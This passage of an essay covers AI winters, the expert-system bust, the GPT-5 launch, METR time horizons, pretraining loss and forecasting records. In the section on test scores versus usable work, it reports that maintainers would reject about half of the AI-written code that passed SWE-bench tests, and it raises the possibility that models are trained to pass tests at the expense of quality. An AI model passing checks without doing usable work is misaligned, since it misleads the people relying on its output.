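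Disappointment also contributed to funding cuts. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year speech-understanding programme, and its officials hoped for a system that could take commands from a pilot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that understood spoken English only when the speaker used a particular word order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later blamed his colleagues, who had promised too much in their first proposals and felt they couldn't promise less in the next ones.

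Comparing AI with other basic computing research that DARPA funded, such as graphics, could help separate the two causes. Both fields should have suffered if the law caused the cuts, but AI should have suffered more if disappointment did. Haigh doesn't give the budgets needed for this comparison. He also thinks it's unclear whether Lighthill's report had much effect outside Britain.

He does have figures for the size of the AI community. SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership therefore grew by about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and about 23% a year after it, during what is usually considered the worst of the first AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% over those nine years, so SIGART's growth didn't simply reflect the ACM's. Mentions of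 artificial intelligence in books also increased during the 1970s.

These numbers show that interest in AI grew while its most famous laboratories were struggling, but not that research funding held up, because joining a society costs much less than running a laboratory. Haigh suspects that the winter gets so much attention in histories of AI because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

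### The expert-system bust

The 1980s boom was built on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write after interviewing a human specialist. The best known, XCON, configured customers' computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason and converse, frightened other governments into spending. DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion a year in 1985. But someone who worked closely with the sellers recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the business never grew very large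 and received more attention than it deserved.

Some researchers were already worried. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case. Within five years, DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought this unlikely, but much of it came true by the end of the decade, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). DARPA, for example, abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987.

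The panel is good evidence that not all experts shared the boom's inflated expectations. Buyers and officials could have heard the warning three years before the market fell. DARPA was more careful when neural networks came back into fashion in the late 1980s. It had MIT's Lincoln Laboratory study them, a change from the informal grants of the 1960s. The study is weaker evidence that people feared hype, since agencies commission studies for many reasons.

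Expert systems then failed for practical reasons. They were unreliable outside the narrow area their rules covered, and they couldn't learn, so people had to update the rules by hand. Lam reports that XCON and its companion system were approaching 20,000 to 30,000 rules by 1990. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989, which few other companies could afford. Firms had bought the software to save on scarce experts but had to hire new ones to maintain it. Even systems that worked often saved little. Senator notes that a program that diagnosed illnesses well didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis takes up only a small part of their time.

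The hardware business collapsed for a different reason. Symbolics and its rivals sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could compete with them, which gave even customers who still believed the claims about AI a reason to switch. A market worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year.

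DARPA's second retreat from AI again had several causes. Its speech recognition work went well, but other parts of Strategic Computing disappointed, and Reagan-era budget cuts limited what the program could attempt. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. The agency turned to fast numerical computing instead.

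This winter does appear in figures on conference attendance and book mentions. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010, books in English mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt doctoral students and young researchers. The slump also wasn't worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

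### Research under other names

Many researchers continued the same work under another name, so conference attendance exaggerates the decline. Companies in the 1990s sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and Oracle built rules into its databases. IBM's speech group had never called its work AI. The title of Phillips's (1999) thesis on the AI start-ups of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, sums up the problem. It is hard to know how much of the fall was relabelling, because attendance figures for AI conferences leave out people who had stopped using the label.

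The semantic web was a plan to label information on the web in a form that programs could reason about, so that software agents could find things and make arrangements for their users. Research on it boomed between 2000 and 2010, but the ACM's classification of computer science files it under information systems rather than AI. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) examined 16 published charts of AI's summers and winters. The charts generally showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned the semantic web.

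Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's averages are less useful for measuring how severe each winter was. They rescaled each chart so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest was −10, so a mild dip in one chart and a total collapse in another get the same score. Their simpler finding, that 16 charts left out a line of research, doesn't depend on the scale. Galanos (2023) similarly argues that the histories of AI and the internet are intertwined, and that historians should stop dividing the past into winters and summers.

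### Neural networks out of favour

Neural networks seem to be the best example of progress that people overlooked because they had dismissed the technology. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with US military funding. It sent signals from a 400-pixel camera through 512 weights to eight outputs, and it learned by adjusting the weights.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of weights can't learn certain patterns, such as answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. These networks add up the weights of the inputs that are on and answer yes if the total is above a threshold.

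1. It must answer no when both inputs are off. The total is then 0, so *t* must be at least 0.
2. It must answer yes when either input is on alone, so each weight must be greater than *t*.
3. The two weights together are then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The network therefore also answers yes when both inputs are on, and that is wrong.

A second layer of weights gets round this, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called back-propagation, which works backwards from the network's errors to find how much each weight contributed to them.

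By then the main AI textbooks no longer taught neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook because, she wrote, no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success". That was a reasonable summary of the results so far, but it didn't tell students that better training methods might change those results.

The dates don't support the idea that a winter hid this progress, though. According to Work's *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), computer scientists had largely abandoned neural networks by the end of the 1960s in favour of symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules. Networks then stayed out of the textbooks throughout the expert-system boom. They returned as it was ending, and publications about them rose tenfold between 1980 and 1990. Haigh thinks that the loss of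 faith in older methods made room for new ones. The cheap computers that replaced expert systems also gave researchers enough power to run larger networks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Enthusiasm for a rival method seems to have harmed neural networks more than disappointment with AI did.

The winter still left a divide between AI and machine learning. Many neural network researchers called their work machine learning, partly to avoid the stigma of AI. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few accepted. In 2009, Hinton and two students had gone to Microsoft and, within months, matched a speech system that had taken the company over a decade to develop. Anyone who followed only work labelled AI could easily have missed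 this.

It is less clear when a careful observer should have noticed that neural networks were promising. In 1975 there was little evidence for it, and more money might not have helped much while computers were slow and training data was scarce. By 1996 banks could buy machines that used neural networks to read cheques, so people who dismissed the whole approach after that were ignoring a working product.

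### What is different now

Private companies now provide most AI funding. Senator cites an estimate of $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024, compared with about $1 billion for expert systems in 1985. The two estimates don't cover the same things, but the 2024 figure is still more than eighty times larger after adjusting for inflation. A change in one agency's rules could no longer affect AI research as much as it did at MIT and Stanford in the 1970s. But many researchers have moved from universities to companies, so they are more exposed to falls in share prices.

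Today's AI products also have far more users than expert systems did. Expert systems were used mostly inside large firms, and each needed its own set of rules, whereas 78% of organisations now use AI for at least one function. Many people can therefore see for themselves what the systems do. Regular use doesn't guarantee a profit, and Senator also cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

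The crowding out that hurt neural networks could happen again. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in its title at the AAAI conference in 2022, and 264 in 2025. If a better method is now being neglected, it may be because language models are doing so well.

Researchers also measure capability much more systematically now. In 1972 the Science Research Council had no agreed tests to consult, and demonstrations could mislead. Lighthill admired SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, but Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably. In 2012, entrants in the ImageNet competition ran their programs on a shared image-recognition task, and the neural network AlexNet easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. An official asking the council's question today could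 start with test results from several consecutive years, rather than having to rely on one mathematician's reading of the field.

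## How product launches and demonstrations are misread as measures of progress

Product launches and demonstrations are poor measures of how fast AI is improving, though many people rely on them. A launch can disappoint because the company promised too much, and a demonstration can impress because somebody picked the best of many attempts.

People misread a disappointing launch as evidence that AI progress has slowed when they compare the product with the company's promise instead of with the earlier trend. If the company raised expectations above what past progress would justify, the product could fall short of them without any slowdown.

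Suppose that a year ago the best AI system could do tasks that take a person 1 hour, that this length has been doubling every year, and that a company hints its next system will manage 10 hours. If the system manages 2 hours, it is on trend but 8 hours short of the hint. If it manages only 1 hour, progress has stopped, and the system is 9 hours short. Buyers would be about equally disappointed in both cases, so we can learn almost nothing from their disappointment about whether progress stayed on trend or stopped.

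### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the company had teased the model for months. On the launch live stream, it presented GPT-5 as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had been like talking to a college student and GPT-5 was like talking to an expert with a doctorate.

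The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI. He said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power as the previous version for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anyone who knew this had reason to expect a model named GPT-5 to bring another huge increase.

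GPT-5's router, the program that chose which of several models should answer each request, broke at launch. A user with a hard question could therefore get an answer from one of the weaker models and mistake it for the best GPT-5 could do. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also lists tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the chatbot's personality among the launch's problems.

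OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn its older models without warning. Some people lost workflows that depended on a particular model, and others lost a persona they had grown attached to. One angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes. Within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the most missed of the older models, and raised usage limits. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that the change had upset some of OpenAI's 700 million weekly users. But a cold manner and usage limits are product faults that don't affect how hard a problem the model can solve.

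Several observers nevertheless concluded that AI was slowing down. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, wrote that "just scaling up is coming to an end", and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that "we have reached a point of diminishing returns". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Some test results supported the observers' view. GPT-5 did about as well on several coding tests as o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and much worse than xAI's Grok 4 on a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI.

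Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that many of these verdicts assumed GPT-5 was a much larger model than its predecessors. Pandey confirmed that it wasn't. This undermines Fleuret's conclusion that scaling up no longer works, because GPT-5 wasn't scaled up. Altman said OpenAI had aimed for a useful model that many people could afford, and GPT-5 was very cheap.

A sceptic could still ask why OpenAI hadn't scaled up if scaling still worked. Roytburg recounts that Altman told reporters the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this in August 2025, and Altman had an obvious interest in people believing it.

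### METR's time horizon

To compare GPT-5 with the earlier trend, we need a measure that stays the same from one model to the next. The best known is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
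2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. METR compares the horizons of successive models to find how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve gives a model's chance of success on a task as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its chance of success had already fallen to 80% on 25-minute tasks. These two figures make *b* about 0.8, which determines the rest of the curve.

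| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5 therefore succeeded at some tasks far longer than its horizon and failed at some far shorter ones. Even among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

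*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated faster doubling since then, about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

### Why steady growth can feel like a stall

Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months, so that after *m* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/6). It would then grow about 28-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but only about 1.6-fold in the four months from o3 to GPT-5. If GPT-4 started with a horizon of 5 minutes, the models would have the following horizons.

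| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Time horizon | Rise since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 5 minutes | |
| o3 | 25 | 90 minutes | 18-fold |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 142 minutes | 1.6-fold |

The growth rate is the same throughout. People heard the name GPT-5 and expected roughly the whole 28-fold rise, but most of it had already reached them in models with other names. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving o3 the name GPT-5. More frequent releases also make each model look less impressive, even if the company's research moves just as fast.

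The real figures are close to this example. METR first estimated o3's horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes, so GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes was a 1.5-fold rise. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" at the time.

Four months is too short to prove much, though. The paper on the method now gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the figure for GPT-5 is kept the same, the rise from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about six and a half months with the original o3 figure, but nearly a year with the newer one. GPT-5 on its own was therefore weak evidence that the trend had either continued or stopped. The better reason to expect more progress in August 2025 was that the trend had already held for six years.

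Results from later models settled the matter. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, less than four months after GPT-5. Its time horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, more than double GPT-5's, according to AXRP's episode 47 (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

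Other measures moved the same way. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-5 scored three points higher than o3, a gain of about 0.8 points a month. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the models of late 2025 had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve many harder coding problems.

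Some people had better grounds for disappointment with GPT-5. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that AI could reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The actual horizon was about a quarter of that. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than usual but without very large jumps. His reasoning was sound because he compared the disappointing result with both a specific prediction and the past trend.

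### What the time horizon leaves out

People also read too much into METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople repost screenshots of it, often implying that AI will soon replace much office work. METR itself warns against several such readings. An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI agent works alone for 8 hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do a day of an employee's work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

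METR has also begun to run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) revised its task set in January and found that it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

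The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

The statistician William Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of task length represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, he recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the worked example, much of the 18-fold rise from GPT-4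 to o3 falls within the easy range, but the whole 1.6-fold rise from o3 to GPT-5 lies beyond it. By this measure, the chart makes the last step look smaller, relative to the earlier ones, than it was.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure can settle whether AI is "hitting the wall" or taking a leap. That would require a scale whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and test scores, time horizons and indices all lack such units. This is a good reason not to argue about the exact shape of a progress curve. It matters less for the claim that AI had reached a plateau in August 2025, because if it had, later models would have failed at the same tasks as GPT-5, whatever the units.

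### Demonstrations that impress too much

A company that demonstrates an AI system chooses what to show. Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly in one attempt out of ten. If its makers film 30 attempts, they have about a 96% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). Viewers who see only a successful attempt can't tell this robot from one that succeeds every time.

Edited demonstrations can also mislead. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person draw a duck and chat about the drawing as it took shape. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. Gemini had produced answers like those in the video, but it couldn't hold the conversation viewers thought they were seeing.

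Even a test run honestly can impress people too much if it is easier than they think. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI advised people not to read much into this, because that year's questions were fairly easy. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Burnham's advice was still sound, because success on an easy exam was weak evidence that AI would go on to prove such theorems.

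People made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek R1 from the one they made with GPT-5. DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released the model on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. Many people concluded that China had caught up and that a leading AI model cost only about $6 million to build. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, fell by 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value.

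The $6 million was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. It left out earlier experiments, salaries, and the further training that turned V3 into R1, so it isn't comparable to an American company's whole budget. DeepSeek had published the figure in December, a month before the panic, and investors had hardly reacted.

R1 was a good model, but it wasn't the most capable one. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 four months earlier and had already announced much better results for o3. Costs in this field fall quickly, so a competitor matching a months-old model at lower cost is roughly what one should expect. Both the astonishment at R1 and the disappointment in August came from what people had expected of each company, which was very little from DeepSeek and a great deal from OpenAI.

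### The scaling wall and OpenAI's loss record

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Commentators took these reports to mean that scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data, had reached its limit. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

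Two years later, outsiders could check these reports better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. He wanted AI companies to use this measure, pretraining loss, in shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word in a text, given the text before it. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

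For example, if a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.34. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code that it had kept out of their training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

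The reports of a scaling wall therefore had a real basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. But GPT-4.5, the model the reports were about, was an exception. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. GPT-4.5 was larger and predicted text better, as scaling should make it do. It was also expensive to run, and OpenAI went back to base models with higher losses.

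People were wrong to infer that AI would stop improving. Pretraining is only one stage of training, and progress in this period came mostly from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. In the clearest example, from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time the reasoning models arrived. The rate of progress did not change on the fourth, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

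A careful reader could have known some of this in November 2024. That September, OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, which did much better than GPT-4o at mathematics. The evidence supported predictions of smaller gains from pretraining, but anyone who predicted a general stall had to ignore a new method that was already working.

Diminishing returns were also expected. Researchers had found years earlier that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable part of the loss by roughly the same percentage. If that cut is 20% and the avoidable loss starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by less, even when scaling works exactly as predicted. Evidence of a wall would have to show that loss fell by less than this rule predicts. OpenAI's chart can't show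 that because it plots loss against dates. Raschka, who thinks pretraining never plateaued, would like to see the same data plotted against computing power.

People could make the opposite mistake about the sharp improvement in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and one shouldn't extend it far into the future. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the line's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample of test code is small.

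Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why loss broke from its earlier trend while two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, which loss doesn't capture because it scores one piece of text at a time. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that capability accelerated sevenfold, nor do the flat years before it mean that capability had stalled.

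### The gap between test scores and usable work

Sceptics have better evidence than disappointing launches. In August 2025, the month of the GPT-5 launch, METR reported that AI agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. In March 2026, according to its *Notes*, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

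This shows that test scores overstate how useful the agents are, but not necessarily how fast they improve. Suppose agents pass 40% of tests one year and 80% the next, and maintainers would reject half of the passing code in both years. The usable share doubles from 20% to 40%, just as the scores double. Scores would exaggerate the pace only if maintainers rejected a growing share of the passing code, which could happen if companies trained their models to pass tests at the expense of other qualities.

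Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. He used figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on their own research work, and compared the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates, derived from Epoch AI's index and METR's chart, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the task length in OpenAI's internal figures grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict.

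One objection Naam discusses is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. If 15% of real tasks were impossible for anyone, GPT-5 would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On the curve from earlier, it reaches that rate only on tasks of less than 5 minutes, so its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to under 5 without any change in the model. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could thus explain a large part of a 33-fold gap, but they wouldn't explain slower growth unless they became more common.

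Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing six models on work that its own staff do, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

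The test also separated two models that are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A company that chose between them by their index scores could easily buy the worse one for this kind of work. But the results come from one organisation at one time, so they can't show how quickly models are getting better at its work. Epoch AI would have to repeat the test with later models to find out.

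METR's November update gives a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be checked, so it is very strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics but much weaker evidence that AI can choose which research is worth doing.

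## Whether capability forecasts swing with the mood, and how wrong they have been

AI's successes in exams and mathematics have mostly come sooner than forecasters expected, while its progress on messier work such as driving has mostly been slower than they expected. Their dates for human-level AI moved later during 2025 and then much earlier in 2026. These swings need to be assessed separately from average error, because either can occur without the other.

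A forecaster is biased if her dates are consistently too early or too late. Her forecasts show excess movement if they swing by more than her new information justifies. Suppose AI wins a certain contest in 2025. A forecaster who predicted 2040 every year from 2015 would be badly biased, though her forecast never moved. Another whose date jumped between 2020 and 2030 with each month's headlines would be right on average, but her forecasts would be useless for planning.

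### Exams and mathematics came early

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked 352 of them in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. Their median date for AI writing a high-school essay that would earn a good grade was 2026. ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022.

The group's later surveys asked about events too far off to score, but the answers show how unsure researchers are of such dates. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. People whose answers depend that much on the wording haven't settled on a view, so mood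 could easily sway them.

Short-range forecasts of test scores are easier to judge. In August 2021 the best AI system scored about 7% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part in such predictions, wrote at the time that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress. The AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting group where Lifland now works, includes his remark in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

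The largest scored record comes from a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers have published results for the first 38 of its 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes concerned AI tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts.

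| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes in the table weren't independent, because anything that made language models improve faster would have raised all four results. They are better read as one large surprise than as four, and one surprise that forecasters gave a 10% or 20% chance isn't strong evidence of poor forecasting. Treating the outcomes as independent would make the forecasts look much worse, since the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

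The other forecasts missed in the same direction, with different forecasters and questions, which makes bias more likely. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

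A test for distortion needs to compare forecasts with a simple rule, and the tournament also allows that comparison. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even it didn't clearly beat the rule. This result covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which favors simple rules. Still, it gives little reason to think that experts' judgment added much to extending the trend.

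Forecasters who know about earlier misses still make similar ones. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was just under five hours, a forecaster writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that this already looked clearly too low by early March. During the summer, as AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster also began to doubt a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though that prediction was harder to judge.

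### Promises that came due too soon

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began selling rides in June 2025, in a small part of Austin and with an employee in each car. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic's figure for its own code was 80%, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

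Anthropic has also said it expects "powerful AI", meaning something far beyond a good programmer, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the prediction as vague and lacking earlier milestones that outsiders could check. It considers the prediction unlikely to come true.

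Executives' promises are a poor sample of forecasts, because executives have products to sell and people remember the promises that failed. But forecasters with no product to sell have also predicted dates that were too early. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from members of the public, has a question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. In early 2020 the median answer was 2050, and by July 2023 it was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open after January 2026.

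This miss is not clear-cut, because the question requires a single system to do several things, including solving the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company whose model can prove famous theorems has little reason to spend money on an old video game, so the question could stay open for years after AI is "weakly general" in any sense the forecasters cared about.

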